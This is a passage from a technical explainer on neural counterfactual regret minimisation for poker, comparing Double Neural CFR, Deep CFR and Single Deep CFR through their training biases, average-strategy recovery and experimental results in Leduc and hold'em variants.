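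Double Neural CFR starts each iteration's training from the previous iteration's weights. Deep CFR can start again from random weights because its memory covers the whole run, but a new network in Double Neural CFR would be trained only on the infosets visited in the current iteration. Continuing to train one network made Deep CFR worse, possibly because the network got stuck in poor solutions, and Li and colleagues try to avoid this by changing the learning rate during training. They halve it when the loss has not improved for ten passes over the data, and reset it to its initial value if the loss still doesn't improve. In Leduc poker with five-chip stacks, an iteration of 100 blocks visits about 620 infosets, and the program makes up to 2,000 passes over them in batches of 256.

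Cumulative regrets can grow in proportion to $\sqrt t$, which would force the network to return larger and larger numbers. Li and colleagues therefore store $\hat R^t = R^t/\sqrt t$ and update it by

$$\hat R^t(I,a) = \frac{\sqrt{t-1}\,\hat R^{t-1}(I,a) + \tilde r^t(I,a)}{\sqrt t}.$$

On iteration 100, the program multiplies the old output by 0.995 and adds a tenth of the new regret. This scaling does not affect the strategy.

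Errors in the old output go into the new target and stay there. Training stops early once the average squared error falls below 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.01. If the errors at an infoset were independent from one iteration to the next, they would add up to about 0.22 after 1,000 iterations, or 22 times the error of a single training run. The error in the unscaled cumulative regret would then grow in proportion to the number of iterations, so the bound for Regression CFR would level off instead of shrinking to zero. Some of the damage is corrected over time, because a good action that a player neglects due to errors keeps accumulating positive regret.

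### Reading a hand as a sequence

Deep CFR's network has a fixed input slot for every position in the betting. Li and colleagues instead use a *recurrent* network, which processes the hand one event at a time, including deals of public cards, and carries a running summary from each event to the next. In Leduc, the input at each step contains the player's private card, any public card, and the latest action, with a bet given as the chips spent so far divided by the stack. The network can therefore handle hands of any length and bets of any size.

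The recurrent part is a *long short-term memory* (LSTM) network, which has learned gates that control how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new event to add. An *attention* layer then gives each step's summary $e_j$ a weight $\alpha_j = \max(w_a \cdot e_j, 0)$. The output depends on the weighted sum of all the summaries:

$$R(I,\cdot \mid \theta) = w_y\, \phi\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j e_j\Big),$$

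where $w_a$ and $w_y$ are learned weights and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. Without attention, the last summary would have to carry everything. The idea is that some moments matter more than others. A helpful public card, for example, may call for more aggressive play from then on.

Li and colleagues compared the LSTM with attention to several other networks on Leduc, including a fully connected one. All of them did about equally well, with the LSTM slightly ahead after many iterations. Their 2018 preprint emphasises the difference more, reporting that recurrent networks with attention found better strategies than the rest after hundreds of iterations.

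### Starting from a table

Because training continues from existing weights, a run can start from a strategy that another program has already computed. If a tabular solver has cumulative regrets $R'(I,a)$, the network first learns to copy them by minimising

$$\sum_{I,a} \left(R(I,a \mid \theta) - R'(I,a)\right)^2,$$

and then carries on with ordinary updates. The strategy network copies the table's strategy totals in the same way. The preprint suggests taking the table from a hand-made abstraction of a large game, solving the small game first and then improving the result without the abstraction.

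The published test is easier than that. Li and colleagues ran ten iterations of tabular CFR, or of sampled CFR+, on Leduc, copied the result into the networks and continued from there. Exploitability kept falling in both cases. Ten iterations leave plenty of room for improvement even in a small game, so the test shows that the handover works but gives little evidence about whether the networks could improve a strong abstract strategy.

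### The written loss and the one used in training

The loss in the conference paper covers every infoset in the game:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta^t) = \sum_{I,a} \begin{cases} \left(R(I,a \mid \theta^{t-1}) + \tilde r^t(I,a) - R(I,a \mid \theta^t)\right)^2 & \text{if the program visited } I,\\ \left(R(I,a \mid \theta^{t-1}) - R(I,a \mid \theta^t)\right)^2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The second line follows MCCFR's rule that an infoset outside the sample gets a regret estimate of zero.

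Li and colleagues do not train on the second line. A large game has far too many unvisited infosets, and they judged that even choosing a suitable sample would take too much memory and computation. They train only on the visited infosets and report that this converges in practice. The loss in the 2018 preprint contains only the visited infosets, so that formula matches the program. The second line was already in the version presented at a 2019 workshop.

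Without the second line, only the choice of starting weights keeps the outputs at unvisited infosets from changing. All infosets share the same weights, so training on one can change the output at another. For an infoset that the program has never visited, a table would contain zero, but the network returns a value extrapolated from other infosets, and the first update adds the new regret to that value.

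### Why visited infosets get too much regret

Leaving out the zeros has another effect, which a short calculation makes precise. Let $p$ be the probability that a single block visits infoset $I$. The chance that at least one of $b$ independent blocks does so is $1-(1-p)^b$. The sampled regret $\tilde r^t$ equals the true regret $r^t$ on average, provided that iterations without a visit count as zero:

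$$r^t(I,a) = \left(1-(1-p)^b\right)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\tilde r^t(I,a) \mid \text{visit}\right] + (1-p)^b \cdot 0.$$

The average over the iterations that do visit $I$ is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde r^t(I,a) \mid \text{visit}\right] = \frac{r^t(I,a)}{1-(1-p)^b}.$$

Every increment in the training data is too large by the factor $1/(1-(1-p)^b)$. In tabular MCCFR the total is still correct, because an entry stays unchanged on iterations that don't sample it.

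A network that generalises can lose this balance. Suppose ten similar hands each have a regret of 1 for raising, and the network gives all ten the same output. Each iteration visits one of them and records a regret of 10 for it. Under the full loss, the target increase is 10 for that hand and 0 for the other nine, so the best shared increase is 1, which is correct. If the program trains only on the visited hand, the shared output rises by 10. The inflation therefore reaches the cumulative regrets to the extent that the network applies what it learned at one infoset to others, and the method needs this generalisation to work with so few visits.

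Larger batches reduce the inflation, but only at infosets that the blocks reach reasonably often.

| Chance that one block visits the infoset | Inflation, $b = 1$ | Inflation, $b = 100$ | Inflation, $b = 5{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10.5 | 1.01 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 20.5 |

The preprint used 5,000 blocks per iteration in its main Leduc runs. The conference paper used 100 for the smallest Leduc game and 500 for the larger ones.

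### When the inflation changes the strategy

An infoset's factor makes the strategy wrong when it changes with the opponent's play. If the factor were the same on every iteration, it would cancel in regret matching.

In the Deep CFR example, passes reach the infoset with probability 0.5 on one iteration and 0.1 on another. Raising has an advantage of 2 and then −3, and calling has an advantage of 0 and then 3.5. The table compares CFR's totals with those of a network that applies every increment in full on every iteration.

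| | Raising, first iteration | Raising, second iteration | Raising, total | Calling, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR's regret | 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Learned with $b = 1$ | 2 | −3 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Learned with $b = 100$ | 1.00 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

CFR raises two thirds of the time. With one block per iteration, the network never raises. With 100 blocks, the error disappears.

The problem returns at infosets deeper in the game. If both probabilities were 10,000 times smaller, at 0.00005 and 0.00001, CFR's total for raising would still be positive, at 0.00007. With 100 blocks the learned total would be about −0.01, so the network would again never raise.

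For rare infosets, the factor is close to $1/(bp)$. Dividing the regret by $p$ cancels the external reach and leaves the advantage, multiplied by a constant that depends only on the traverser's sampling probabilities. Under robust sampling with a uniform draw, those probabilities are the same in every iteration, so Double Neural CFR adds up unweighted advantages at rare infosets. At common ones, it adds up regrets as CFR does.

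The scaling by $\sqrt t$ creates another distortion at rare infosets, and it would affect even a network that never generalised. Suppose the program visits an infoset on iteration 1, records a regret of 1, and does not return until iteration 101. Under the full loss with scaled regrets, the output should shrink on every iteration, reaching 0.1 after iteration 100. If the network isn't trained on that infoset between visits, the output stays at 1. The update on iteration 101 then multiplies it by $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so the old regret counts ten times as much as a new regret of the same size. This gives extra weight to early iterations, when both players' strategies were at their worst.

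### Adding up the records first

The calculation depends on how the program combines regrets from different blocks. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix stores each block's regrets separately, and the main algorithm then adds up the records for each infoset before training. At this step, a comment in the preprint's version of the algorithm refers to the mini-batch formula, which divides the sum by $b$. The addition matters a great deal, but the division does not affect the strategy.

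If the training data had several records for an infoset, a network fitted by squared error would learn their average. Suppose 100 blocks each have a 0.1 chance of visiting the infoset above, where raising has an advantage of −3. About ten blocks visit it, and each records about −3 if it follows all the traverser's actions. The sum of these records divided by 100 is about −0.3, the correct regret. Their average is about −3, and using more blocks would not change it.

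Xu and colleagues prove the version without the addition. Their Theorem 1 considers a network trained on separate records from outcome sampling and shows that its expected target at any sampled infoset is

$$\frac{r^t(I,a)}{\pi^{\xi^t}(I)},$$

where $\pi^{\xi^t}(I)$ is the probability that an episode reaches the infoset under the sampling strategy. The proof is the same step as above, dividing an average over all episodes by the chance of a visit, and the result matches the inflation formula with $b = 1$. If a program adds up such a network's outputs over the iterations, the denominators change from one iteration to the next and the total departs from CFR's regret.

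Xu and colleagues' own remedy does not restore CFR's weights either. It removes the traverser's sampling probabilities from the denominator and leaves the external reach, so the network accumulates advantages, which they interpret as a weighted form of CFR. Double Neural CFR does much the same at rare infosets by accident. In an ablation on four games, Xu and colleagues' method worked better with advantages than with regrets, and the gap grew with the complexity of the game. They attribute this to the wide spread of reach-weighted regrets, which Deep CFR's targets avoid. This suggests that the inflation in Double Neural CFR may also help by keeping the targets at rare infosets from becoming vanishingly small.

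### The evidence from experiments

Brown and colleagues wrote that Double Neural CFR may not be theoretically sound, and noted that Li and colleagues had tested it only on small games in their preprint. Li and colleagues proved that mini-batch estimates are right on average, but their proof does not cover a network trained only on visited infosets, so their evidence for the method is experimental.

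The most relevant test uses small batches in five-chip Leduc, which has about 11,000 infosets. With batches of 50, 100 and 500 blocks, the program visited 3.08%, 5.59% and 13.06% of the infosets in each iteration. Exploitability fell below 0.1 chips per game within 1,000 iterations in all three cases. The networks did slightly better than tabular MCCFR, which Li and colleagues credit to generalisation, since tabular MCCFR does not update infosets that it does not visit.

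The bias should have affected these runs, because an infoset with a 5.59% chance of a visit per iteration has its increments inflated about 18 times. The runs still converged, which suggests that the inflation factors were fairly stable between iterations, or that the infosets where they changed most had little effect on exploitability. The runs do not rule out a floor on exploitability somewhere below 0.1. In the preprint, with 5,000 blocks per iteration, exploitability reached 0.02 after 1,000 iterations, similar to the tabular method. But larger batches reduce both noise and bias, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects. Training on the full loss would have separated them, and with only 11,000 infosets it would have taken little compute.

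"Unseen" infosets may also have been visited in other iterations. The program visits 5.59% of infosets per iteration, so it visits the average infoset on about 56 of the 1,000 iterations. The test shows that the network can go many iterations without data on an infoset and still play it reasonably well. It does not show how the network plays infosets that the program has never visited, which Milec and colleagues tested for Deep CFR.

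Li and colleagues tested the two networks separately by replacing one table at a time. Using a network for regrets and a table for the average strategy gave only slightly better results than using two networks. Using a table for regrets and a network for the average strategy gave a similar result, so neither network reduced accuracy much in Leduc.

To test compression, Li and colleagues trained networks with running summaries of 8 and 16 numbers, which have 1,048 and 2,608 parameters. Both networks converged, although the regret table has more than 11,083 entries. Networks this small cannot memorise the table, so some of their accuracy must come from patterns that infosets share. The saving grows with the size of the game. The method also converged on Leduc with larger stacks.

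| Leduc stacks | Infosets | Network parameters | Infosets per parameter | Infosets visited per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 chips | about 11,000 | 2,608 | 4 | 5.59% |
| 10 chips | about 300,000 | 7,424 | 40 | 2.39% |
| 15 chips | about 3 million | 23,360 | 128 | 0.53% |

The ratios leave out the records that the program holds during an iteration, but visiting 0.53% of three million infosets produces only about 16,000 of them.

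A much harder test used a version of no-limit hold'em that has four actions per decision and stops when the first three public cards appear. It has over 200 million infosets, and each iteration visited about 0.01% of them. Even 1,000 iterations could reach at most a tenth of the infosets, so most of the strategy has to come from generalisation. Li and colleagues trained networks with 608 to 71,168 parameters, and the larger ones generally reached lower exploitability. They also varied the number of training steps per iteration from 200 to 10,000, which changed the level at which exploitability settled, as it did for Deep CFR.

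## Recovering the average strategy

A trained regret network gives a player's current strategy, but CFR's guarantee covers only the reach-weighted average of all the strategies in the run. In a large game, that average is too big to store in a table, so most neural methods approximate it, in addition to approximating the regrets. Deep CFR trains a network on a sample of past strategies, and Double Neural CFR trains one on a running total of them. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) introduced Single Deep CFR, which avoids this second approximation by keeping all the old regret networks.

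### Deep CFR's policy network

When player 2 is the traverser, an external-sampling pass has to look up player 1's strategy at every infoset of player 1 that it visits, because it samples an action there. Deep CFR stores this strategy $\sigma^t(I)$, along with the infoset and the iteration number, in a strategy memory. The memory holds 40 million records and uses reservoir sampling once it is full. At the end of the run, the program trains a *policy network* $\Pi$ to minimise the following loss, averaged over the records in the memory:

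$$t \sum_a \left(\Pi(I,a) - \sigma^t(I,a)\right)^2.$$

The average strategy weights each iteration by the player's own reach, yet no reach probability appears in this loss. As with the advantages, the number of records does the weighting. A pass with player 2 as traverser visits a history $h$ in player 1's infoset $I$ if chance deals the right cards and player 1 samples the right actions. Player 2's choices make no difference, because the pass tries all of them. The probability of visiting $h$ is therefore $\pi_1^{\sigma^t}(h)\,\pi_c(h)$, where $\pi_c(h)$ is chance's share of the reach. Under perfect recall, player 1's share is the same for every history in $I$, so $K$ passes on iteration $t$ add an average of

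$$K\, \pi_1^{\sigma^t}(I) \sum_{h \in I} \pi_c(h)$$

records. The sum over chance is the same on every iteration and cancels when the network averages the records, which leaves weights proportional to $\pi_1^{\sigma^t}(I)$. Multiplying each record's loss by $t$ turns this into Linear CFR's average.

For example, suppose that in Kuhn poker player 1 always checks the queen on iteration 1 and calls if player 2 bets. On iteration 2, player 1 checks the queen with probability 0.1 and folds to a bet. Player 1 gets the queen in a third of all deals, so 9,000 passes on each iteration produce about 3,000 records of calling on iteration 1 and 300 records of folding on iteration 2. Averaging the records gives a 91% probability of calling, which is the correct average strategy with equal weights. Linear weights count iteration 2 twice, so the probability becomes 3,000/3,600, or 83%.

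Storing player 1's strategies while player 1 is the traverser would give the wrong weights. The pass would try both checking and betting with the queen, so it would reach the infoset whenever player 2 samples a bet. If player 2 bets equally often on both iterations, the memory gets equal numbers of records from each, and the average strategy calls only 50% of the time.

The memory is still only a sample, and Steinberger proved that it need not match the true average even if every advantage network is perfect. Any finite number of passes can miss an infoset on a given iteration, and the memory then lacks that iteration's strategy there. A large game can also have more infosets than the memory can hold. The theorem does not quantify the resulting error, and the policy network adds a fitting error.

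### Double Neural CFR's strategy network

Double Neural CFR learns the numerator of the average strategy, the running total $S^t(I,a) = \sum_{t'=1}^t \pi_p^{\sigma^{t'}}(I)\,\sigma^{t'}(I,a)$. Its strategy network has the same design as its regret network and learns by the same bootstrapping. On each iteration, the target at a visited infoset is

$$S(I,a \mid \theta^{t-1}) + \pi_p^{\sigma^t}(I)\,\sigma^t(I,a).$$

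Training minimises the squared distance between the outputs and these targets, and dividing each output by their sum gives the average strategy. In the queen example, the totals for calling and folding are 1 and 0 after the first iteration and 1 and 0.1 after the second, so the player calls 1/1.1 of the time, which is again about 91%.

The program computes the reach exactly by multiplying the player's own action probabilities along the path. Repeated visits to an infoset within one iteration therefore produce identical records. The program deletes these duplicates, whereas it adds up repeated regret records. The strategy network does not influence play during the run, so, as Li and colleagues note, a program can save the increments from several iterations and train on them together.

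Double Neural CFR uses squared error instead of maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a network to a probability distribution. Maximum likelihood needs the strategies from the whole run, because fitting only the latest ones would reproduce the latest strategy, and storing them all takes a great deal of memory. A reservoir would limit the memory, but in the paper's tests this version had high variance and could not reach low exploitability. Squared error works with increments because its targets can be any numbers, including running totals that do not add up to 1.

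Their comparison changed both the loss and the data, so it does not show that maximum likelihood itself was the problem. Brown and colleagues point out that the policy network can use any Bregman divergence as its loss, because the best single prediction for several targets is then their mean. Bregman divergences include squared error and the log loss used in maximum likelihood. Deep CFR combines squared error with a reservoir, and Xu and colleagues do the same for the average strategy, even though they bootstrap their advantage network and clear its data on every iteration.

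A disadvantage of running totals is that they can span a much wider range than the probabilities between 0 and 1 that Deep CFR's policy network learns. After 1,000 iterations, a total can be as high as 1,000 at an infoset that the player always plays towards, and about 0.01 at one with a typical reach of 0.00001. Li and colleagues stop training the strategy network when the average squared error falls below 10⁻⁵. That is a typical error of 0.003, which could badly distort the smaller total. The damage to exploitability is limited because the player rarely reaches such an infoset.

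### The bias from recording at the traverser's infosets

Double Neural CFR also records strategies at the traverser's own infosets, which would give the wrong weights in Deep CFR. Multiplying by the exact reach corrects most of the error, but the program adds nothing to the total on iterations that miss the infoset. Each iteration therefore counts in proportion to the chance of visiting the infoset, which depends on the opponent.

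Suppose a player reaches an infoset with probability 0.5 throughout a long run, always calling there in the first half of the run and always folding in the second. The average strategy calls half the time. If the opponent's play makes the chance of a visit 10% per iteration in the first half and 50% in the second, the total for folding is five times the total for calling, and the learned strategy calls only 17% of the time. Larger batches reduce this bias at infosets that the program visits on nearly every iteration. Generalisation can also reduce it. If ten similar hands share one output and the program visits one of them on each iteration, the shared total rises by a full increment every time, as it should.

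Li and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the estimate may be biased. Dividing each increment by the probability of a visit would remove the bias, but they found that the biased version converged better because it had much lower variance. Recording at the opponent's infosets, as Deep CFR does, would collect far fewer records per pass, because the pass follows only one action there.

### Drawing one network for a whole game

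Single Deep CFR stores the advantage network from every iteration, because each network determines that iteration's strategy. At the start of each game, the player draws one network at random, with probability proportional to its iteration number, and follows its strategy until the game ends.

This plays exactly the average strategy. Let $w_t$ be the probability of drawing iteration $t$'s network, so that the $w_t$ add up to 1. The opponent cannot see the draw, so it does not affect the opponent's play or the cards. The probability of drawing network $t$ and then reaching infoset $I$ is therefore

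$$w_t\, \pi_p^{\sigma^t}(I)\, \pi_{-p}(I),$$

where $\pi_{-p}(I)$ is the external reach. Among the games that reach $I$, the external reach cancels, and the probability of taking action $a$ there is

$$\frac{\sum_t w_t\, \pi_p^{\sigma^t}(I)\, \sigma^t(I,a)}{\sum_t w_t\, \pi_p^{\sigma^t}(I)} = \bar\sigma_p(I,a).$$

With $w_t$ proportional to $t$, this is Linear CFR's average strategy.

The two ways of playing also agree over whole games. Consider a player who follows $\bar\sigma_p$ directly, choosing independently at each decision, and multiply the formula above over all that player's decisions on the way to a terminal history $z$. Each numerator is the denominator at the player's next decision, so they cancel in turn. The first denominator is 1, and the product is

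$$\sum_t w_t\, \pi_p^{\sigma^t}(z).$$

This is also the player's contribution to the probability of $z$ when they draw one network per game. Each way the game can end therefore has the same probability under both methods, so no opponent can tell them apart by playing.

The player must not draw a new network at each decision. In the queen example, with equal weights, the results are as follows.

| Player 1's strategy with the queen | Checks | Calls a bet after checking |
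|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Iteration 2 | 10% | 0% |
| Average strategy | 55% | 91% |
| One draw per game | 55% | 91% |
| New draw at each decision | 55% | 50% |

With one draw per game, player 1 uses the first network in half the games and always checks. In the other half, player 1 uses the second network and checks a tenth of the time. Player 1 therefore checks in 55% of games, and about 91% of those games use the first network, which is the one that calls. Drawing again after the check ignores this and gives the plain average, which has no guarantee. With Linear CFR's weights, player 1 should call 83% of the time after checking, but would call only a third of the time with a new draw.

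### Testing the methods on the same networks

Deep CFR and Single Deep CFR train their advantage networks identically, so Steinberger used the same advantage networks for both in each run. Any difference in results then comes only from how they compute the average strategy.

The Leduc poker experiment used settings that favoured Deep CFR. Each memory held a million records, and each network had more parameters than the game has states. Each iteration made 1,500 passes, and the policy network trained for 5,000 steps with batches of 2,048. Averaged over five runs, Single Deep CFR still had lower exploitability than Deep CFR.

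The gap was smaller in a variant with 12 ranks and up to six bets per round. Steinberger suspects that small errors in action probabilities matter less there than in ordinary Leduc, which has only three ranks, so a slight deviation can reveal a lot about a player's card.

The larger test used 5-flop hold'em, a version of flop hold'em that deals five public cards at once instead of three. Each iteration used 300,000 passes, and the policy networks trained for 20,000 steps with batches of 20,480. Every 30 iterations, up to iteration 300, Single Deep CFR and Deep CFR played 3 million hands against each other. Averaged over five runs, Single Deep CFR clearly won. Steinberger plotted its winnings on a scale from −10 to 40 mbb/g, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±6 mbb/g. He considers 10 mbb/g a good margin between human players in limit hold'em.

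The strategy memories were full by iteration 120 in every run. Single Deep CFR was well ahead before then, so the records that reservoir sampling discards cannot explain the whole lead. The rest must come from the limited number of passes and the policy network's fit.

Steinberger also measured how far apart the two average strategies were after 180 iterations. He had Single Deep CFR play 200,000 games for each player against an opponent that chose actions at random, and at each decision he added up the absolute differences between the two strategies' action probabilities.

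| Player actions so far | Average difference | Decisions measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 200,000 |
| 1 | 0.013 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 80,000 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 83,000 |
| 4 | 0.113 | 37,000 |
| 5 | 0.175 | 5,000 |

Single Deep CFR reproduces the average of the shared networks exactly, so these differences are the policy network's errors. A difference of 0.175 means choosing a different action about 9% of the time. The errors are larger later in the game, where the strategy memory has fewer records of each situation.

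These results support the theory, but they come from one researcher and only from poker. The 5-flop hold'em match shows which strategy wins head to head, but a strategy can win that way without being less exploitable.

### Storage and evaluation

Deep CFR's network for large poker games takes less than 400 kilobytes. In 5-flop hold'em, all of Single Deep CFR's networks took 120 megabytes on disk, while each of Deep CFR's strategy memories took about 25 gigabytes during training. Steinberger estimates that even 25,000 networks would need only 10 gigabytes, and the program never has to load them all at once. After training, Deep CFR needs less storage than Single Deep CFR because it can delete its strategy memories and keep one small policy network.

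Brown and colleagues mention keeping only some of the networks, as does *DREAM* (2020), a later paper on learning from played episodes. Steinberger tested this in Leduc with reservoirs of 10 to 1,000 networks. Exploitability levelled off and oscillated once the number of iterations exceeded the reservoir's capacity, even when it could hold 1,000 networks.

Choosing an action takes one network evaluation, as in Deep CFR, however long the run was. To compute the full action probabilities at an infoset, the program needs each network's strategy there and its reach probability, so it has to evaluate every stored network at each of the player's decisions on the way. In poker, this typically takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor. If the program follows a game from the start, it can save the reach probabilities and evaluate each network only once per decision. It can also drop any network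 that gives zero probability to an action the player has taken.

Double Neural CFR could store its regret networks in the same way, because the proof does not depend on how the networks were trained. This would remove the bias in its average strategy, but in small games it would defeat the purpose of compression. A thousand copies of the 2,608-parameter network for five-chip Leduc contain 2.6 million numbers, while the game has only about 11,000 infosets. In flop hold'em, by contrast, 450 of Deep CFR's networks contain about 45 million numbers per player, while the game has over a billion infosets.

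## What the two methods achieved in poker

Brown and colleagues computed the exploitability of Deep CFR's strategies in flop hold'em and played matches against other programs in limit Texas hold'em. Li and colleagues measured Double Neural CFR's exploitability in small games and played matches in no-limit Texas hold'em.

Both groups compared their method with *neural fictitious self-play* (NFSP), introduced by Heinrich and Silver in 2016 and then the leading neural method for games with hidden information. In NFSP, each player trains two networks. One learns by trial and error to win as much as possible against the opponent's average strategy so far. The other learns to imitate the player's own past choices, which gives that player's average strategy.

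### Flop hold'em

Deep CFR reached an exploitability of 37 mbb/g in flop hold'em, while NFSP levelled off at 47 mbb/g. Brown and colleagues gave NFSP the same network design as Deep CFR and reported its best result from a search over settings, so a smaller network or careless tuning cannot explain the gap. The gap is more than four times the standard deviation across repeated runs of Deep CFR. Because these figures are the sum of both players' exploitabilities, a perfect opponent who alternated seats would win about 18.5 mbb/g from Deep CFR and 23.5 mbb/g from NFSP.

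Brown and colleagues also compared Deep CFR with abstractions, which grouped the game's more than a billion decisions into clusters using measures designed for poker. They solved each abstract game with a sampled version of Linear CFR. With fewer clusters, exploitability fell sooner but stopped at a higher level. Deep CFR's final exploitability was close to that of the abstraction with 3.6 million clusters, each covering about 300 decisions on average. Deep CFR visited far fewer nodes and did not use the poker knowledge that went into the clusters.

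"Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization" also reports a tabular solution of a lossless version of the game, which merges only hands that differ by a swap of suits. Deep CFR converged with 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than this tabular method. However, the lossless table has no approximation error, so it keeps improving after Deep CFR has levelled off.

Deep CFR ended up more exploitable with fewer training steps or a smaller network, while the number of passes per iteration affected only how fast it converged. With more passes, it needed fewer iterations but visited more nodes in total.

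Milec and colleagues found that a network can also be too large. When they ran Single Deep CFR in 5-flop hold'em, a network with about 111,000 parameters did better than one with 30,000 and one with 418,000. The largest network may have had too few training examples, because their program used about 4 million per iteration, a tenth of the number in Brown and colleagues' runs.

### Limit Texas hold'em

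In limit Texas hold'em, Brown and colleagues matched Deep CFR and NFSP against each other and against the solutions of three abstractions. The table gives winnings in mbb/g, each with a margin of ±2.

| Player | Against NFSP | Against 3.3 million buckets | Against 33 million buckets | Against 330 million buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CFR | +43 | +6 | −6 | −11 |
| NFSP | | −40 | −49 | −55 |

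Deep CFR did 43 to 46 mbb/g better than NFSP against each abstraction, about the same as its margin over NFSP when the two played each other.

An equilibrium strategy that alternates seats cannot lose on average, so a loss puts a lower limit on exploitability. A perfect opponent could win at least 11 mbb/g from Deep CFR's strategy and at least 55 mbb/g from NFSP's. Deep CFR's win against the smallest abstraction sets no upper limit, because the abstract strategies do not adapt to exploit its mistakes. The CFR+ solution of 2015 is exploitable by less than 1 mbb/g, so Deep CFR's strategy is at least ten times as exploitable. But the CFR+ run needed about 11 terabytes for its tables, while Deep CFR's final network takes less than 400 kilobytes.

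For comparison, Brown and colleagues cite Polaris, a program that beat professional players by about 52 ± 10 mbb/g in 2007. Its largest abstractions had roughly 300 million buckets, and Deep CFR lost narrowly to an abstraction of that size. This suggests Deep CFR would have been competitive with those professionals, although a result against one opponent doesn't always carry over to another.

### Nodes, time and memory

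Researchers can measure a run's efficiency by the number of game-tree nodes it visits, the time it takes, or the memory it uses. The neural methods look best by node count, because a network can apply what it learns at one node to many similar situations.

In flop hold'em, Deep CFR visited fewer nodes than NFSP to reach a given exploitability. Double Neural CFR's advantage over NFSP was much larger in Leduc poker with five-chip stacks. To reach an exploitability of 0.06 chips per game, Li and colleagues needed at most 10⁶ nodes with Double Neural CFR and about 10⁹ with NFSP. A tabular form of fictitious play, which makes full passes over the game, needed about 10⁷.

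Part of the thousandfold gap may come from NFSP's settings. Li and colleagues used the settings from the original NFSP paper, including a network with a single layer of 64 units. Brown and colleagues' own version of NFSP reached an average exploitability of 37 mbb/g in ordinary Leduc, much lower than the original paper had reported. The two groups used different versions of Leduc, so their results do not show how much better settings would have narrowed the gap.

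Node counts leave out the time spent training the networks. In Deep CFR's main flop hold'em run, the advantage networks train on about 4,000 examples for every pass through the game. Brown and colleagues found that Deep CFR's advantage over NFSP was smaller in time than in nodes, because both methods spend most of their time on training. They also note that a tabular solver avoids this overhead. Deep CFR's lead over the lossless table is therefore in samples, and does not show that Deep CFR finished sooner.

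The same applies to Double Neural CFR. In Leduc with five-chip stacks, one iteration can process about 1.2 million training examples, which is more than the number of nodes the program visits in the whole run. The number of nodes visited matters most when playing the game takes a lot of time or resources. In poker, a program can play out a hand with very little computation, so running time is usually the more useful measure.

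Deep CFR saves memory only after training. During training, the abstraction with 3.6 million clusters needs at most about 22 million numbers for its regrets and average strategy, since limit poker allows at most three actions per decision. Deep CFR's memories hold up to 120 million records, each containing several numbers. After training, Deep CFR keeps one policy network with 98,948 parameters, while the abstraction needs about 11 million numbers for its average strategy, plus a way to look up each hand's cluster.

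Double Neural CFR also saves memory during training, because it clears its records after every iteration. Li and colleagues measure the saving by the number of infosets per network parameter, which is 128 in Leduc with 15-chip stacks. They also plotted running time against the share of infosets visited per iteration, which determines how many records the program has to hold, at several levels of exploitability between 1 and 0.005. Memory fell faster than running time rose, with a slope of −5, where −1 would be an even exchange. A Leduc table fits on any computer, though, so the saving is useful only in games whose tables do not fit.

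### No-limit Texas hold'em

Li and colleagues used Double Neural CFR to build a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It beat the program ABS-CFR by 9.8 ± 4.1 chips per game, or 98 ± 41 mbb/g, since the big blind is 100 chips. ABS-CFR is an improved version of the program that came third in the 2018 Annual Computer Poker Competition. ABS-CFR groups the cards into up to 50,000 buckets per betting round and allows seven actions per decision. Its strategy covers about 20 billion infosets and takes 80 gigabytes to store.

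Double Neural CFR produced only part of the winning program. The rest follows DeepStack, a 2017 program that beat professional players, which Li and colleagues rebuilt from its published description. The program has three parts:

- **Value networks.** These networks take the size of the pot and each player's *range*, meaning the probability of every hand the player could hold, and estimate the counterfactual values of those hands. With them, a solver can stop partway through a hand instead of following every line of play to the end.
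- **A blueprint.** Double Neural CFR computed this strategy in advance for the early part of a hand, up to the first three public cards. It allowed only eight actions per decision, but this reduced game still has about 80 billion infosets, and each iteration visited about 0.001% of them.
- **Re-solving.** In later betting rounds, the program treats the current situation as a new, smaller game and runs CFR on it during play, using the value networks to estimate what happens beyond the point where it stops.

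The blueprint network had only about a million parameters, but the value networks took a lot of computation to train. To train the one for the fourth public card, Li and colleagues solved nine million random situations with 1,000 iterations of CFR+ each. This took more than 60 days on 1,500 machines with 32 processor cores each, or about 69 million core-hours. The network for the first three public cards took about another week on similar hardware.

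These parts can beat this kind of opponent without Double Neural CFR. When Li and colleagues tested their copy of DeepStack, it beat an improved version of the same competition program by 120 mbb/g. That is slightly more than the 98 mbb/g won by the program with the neural blueprint, though the difference is well within the margin of error. The win over ABS-CFR is therefore weak evidence for the two networks.

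Li and colleagues tested the neural blueprint by playing their program against a version that used the same value networks and re-solving but computed its blueprint with tabular CFR. The neural program won by 0.7 ± 2.2 chips per game, which is a tie within the margin of error. Its blueprint network has 1,070,592 parameters, or one for every 75,000 infosets in the reduced game, so it is far smaller than the table it replaced, with no measurable loss of strength. However, the margin of error is ±22 mbb/g, too wide to detect a loss as large as the 11 mbb/g that separated Deep CFR from the largest abstraction in limit hold'em.

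The 80 gigabytes for ABS-CFR are not directly comparable with the size of the blueprint network. ABS-CFR stores a strategy for all four betting rounds and looks up its moves, whereas the neural program computes its later moves during play and also stores the value networks.

### Re-tests in 2025 and 2026

Beating NFSP was a stronger result in 2019 than it is now. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) compared NFSP with several general-purpose *policy gradient* methods on small board games in which players cannot see all of each other's moves. Policy gradient methods directly raise the probability of actions that earned more reward than expected. NFSP matched them in a few cases but usually ended with higher exploitability, and it was not competitive in direct matches.

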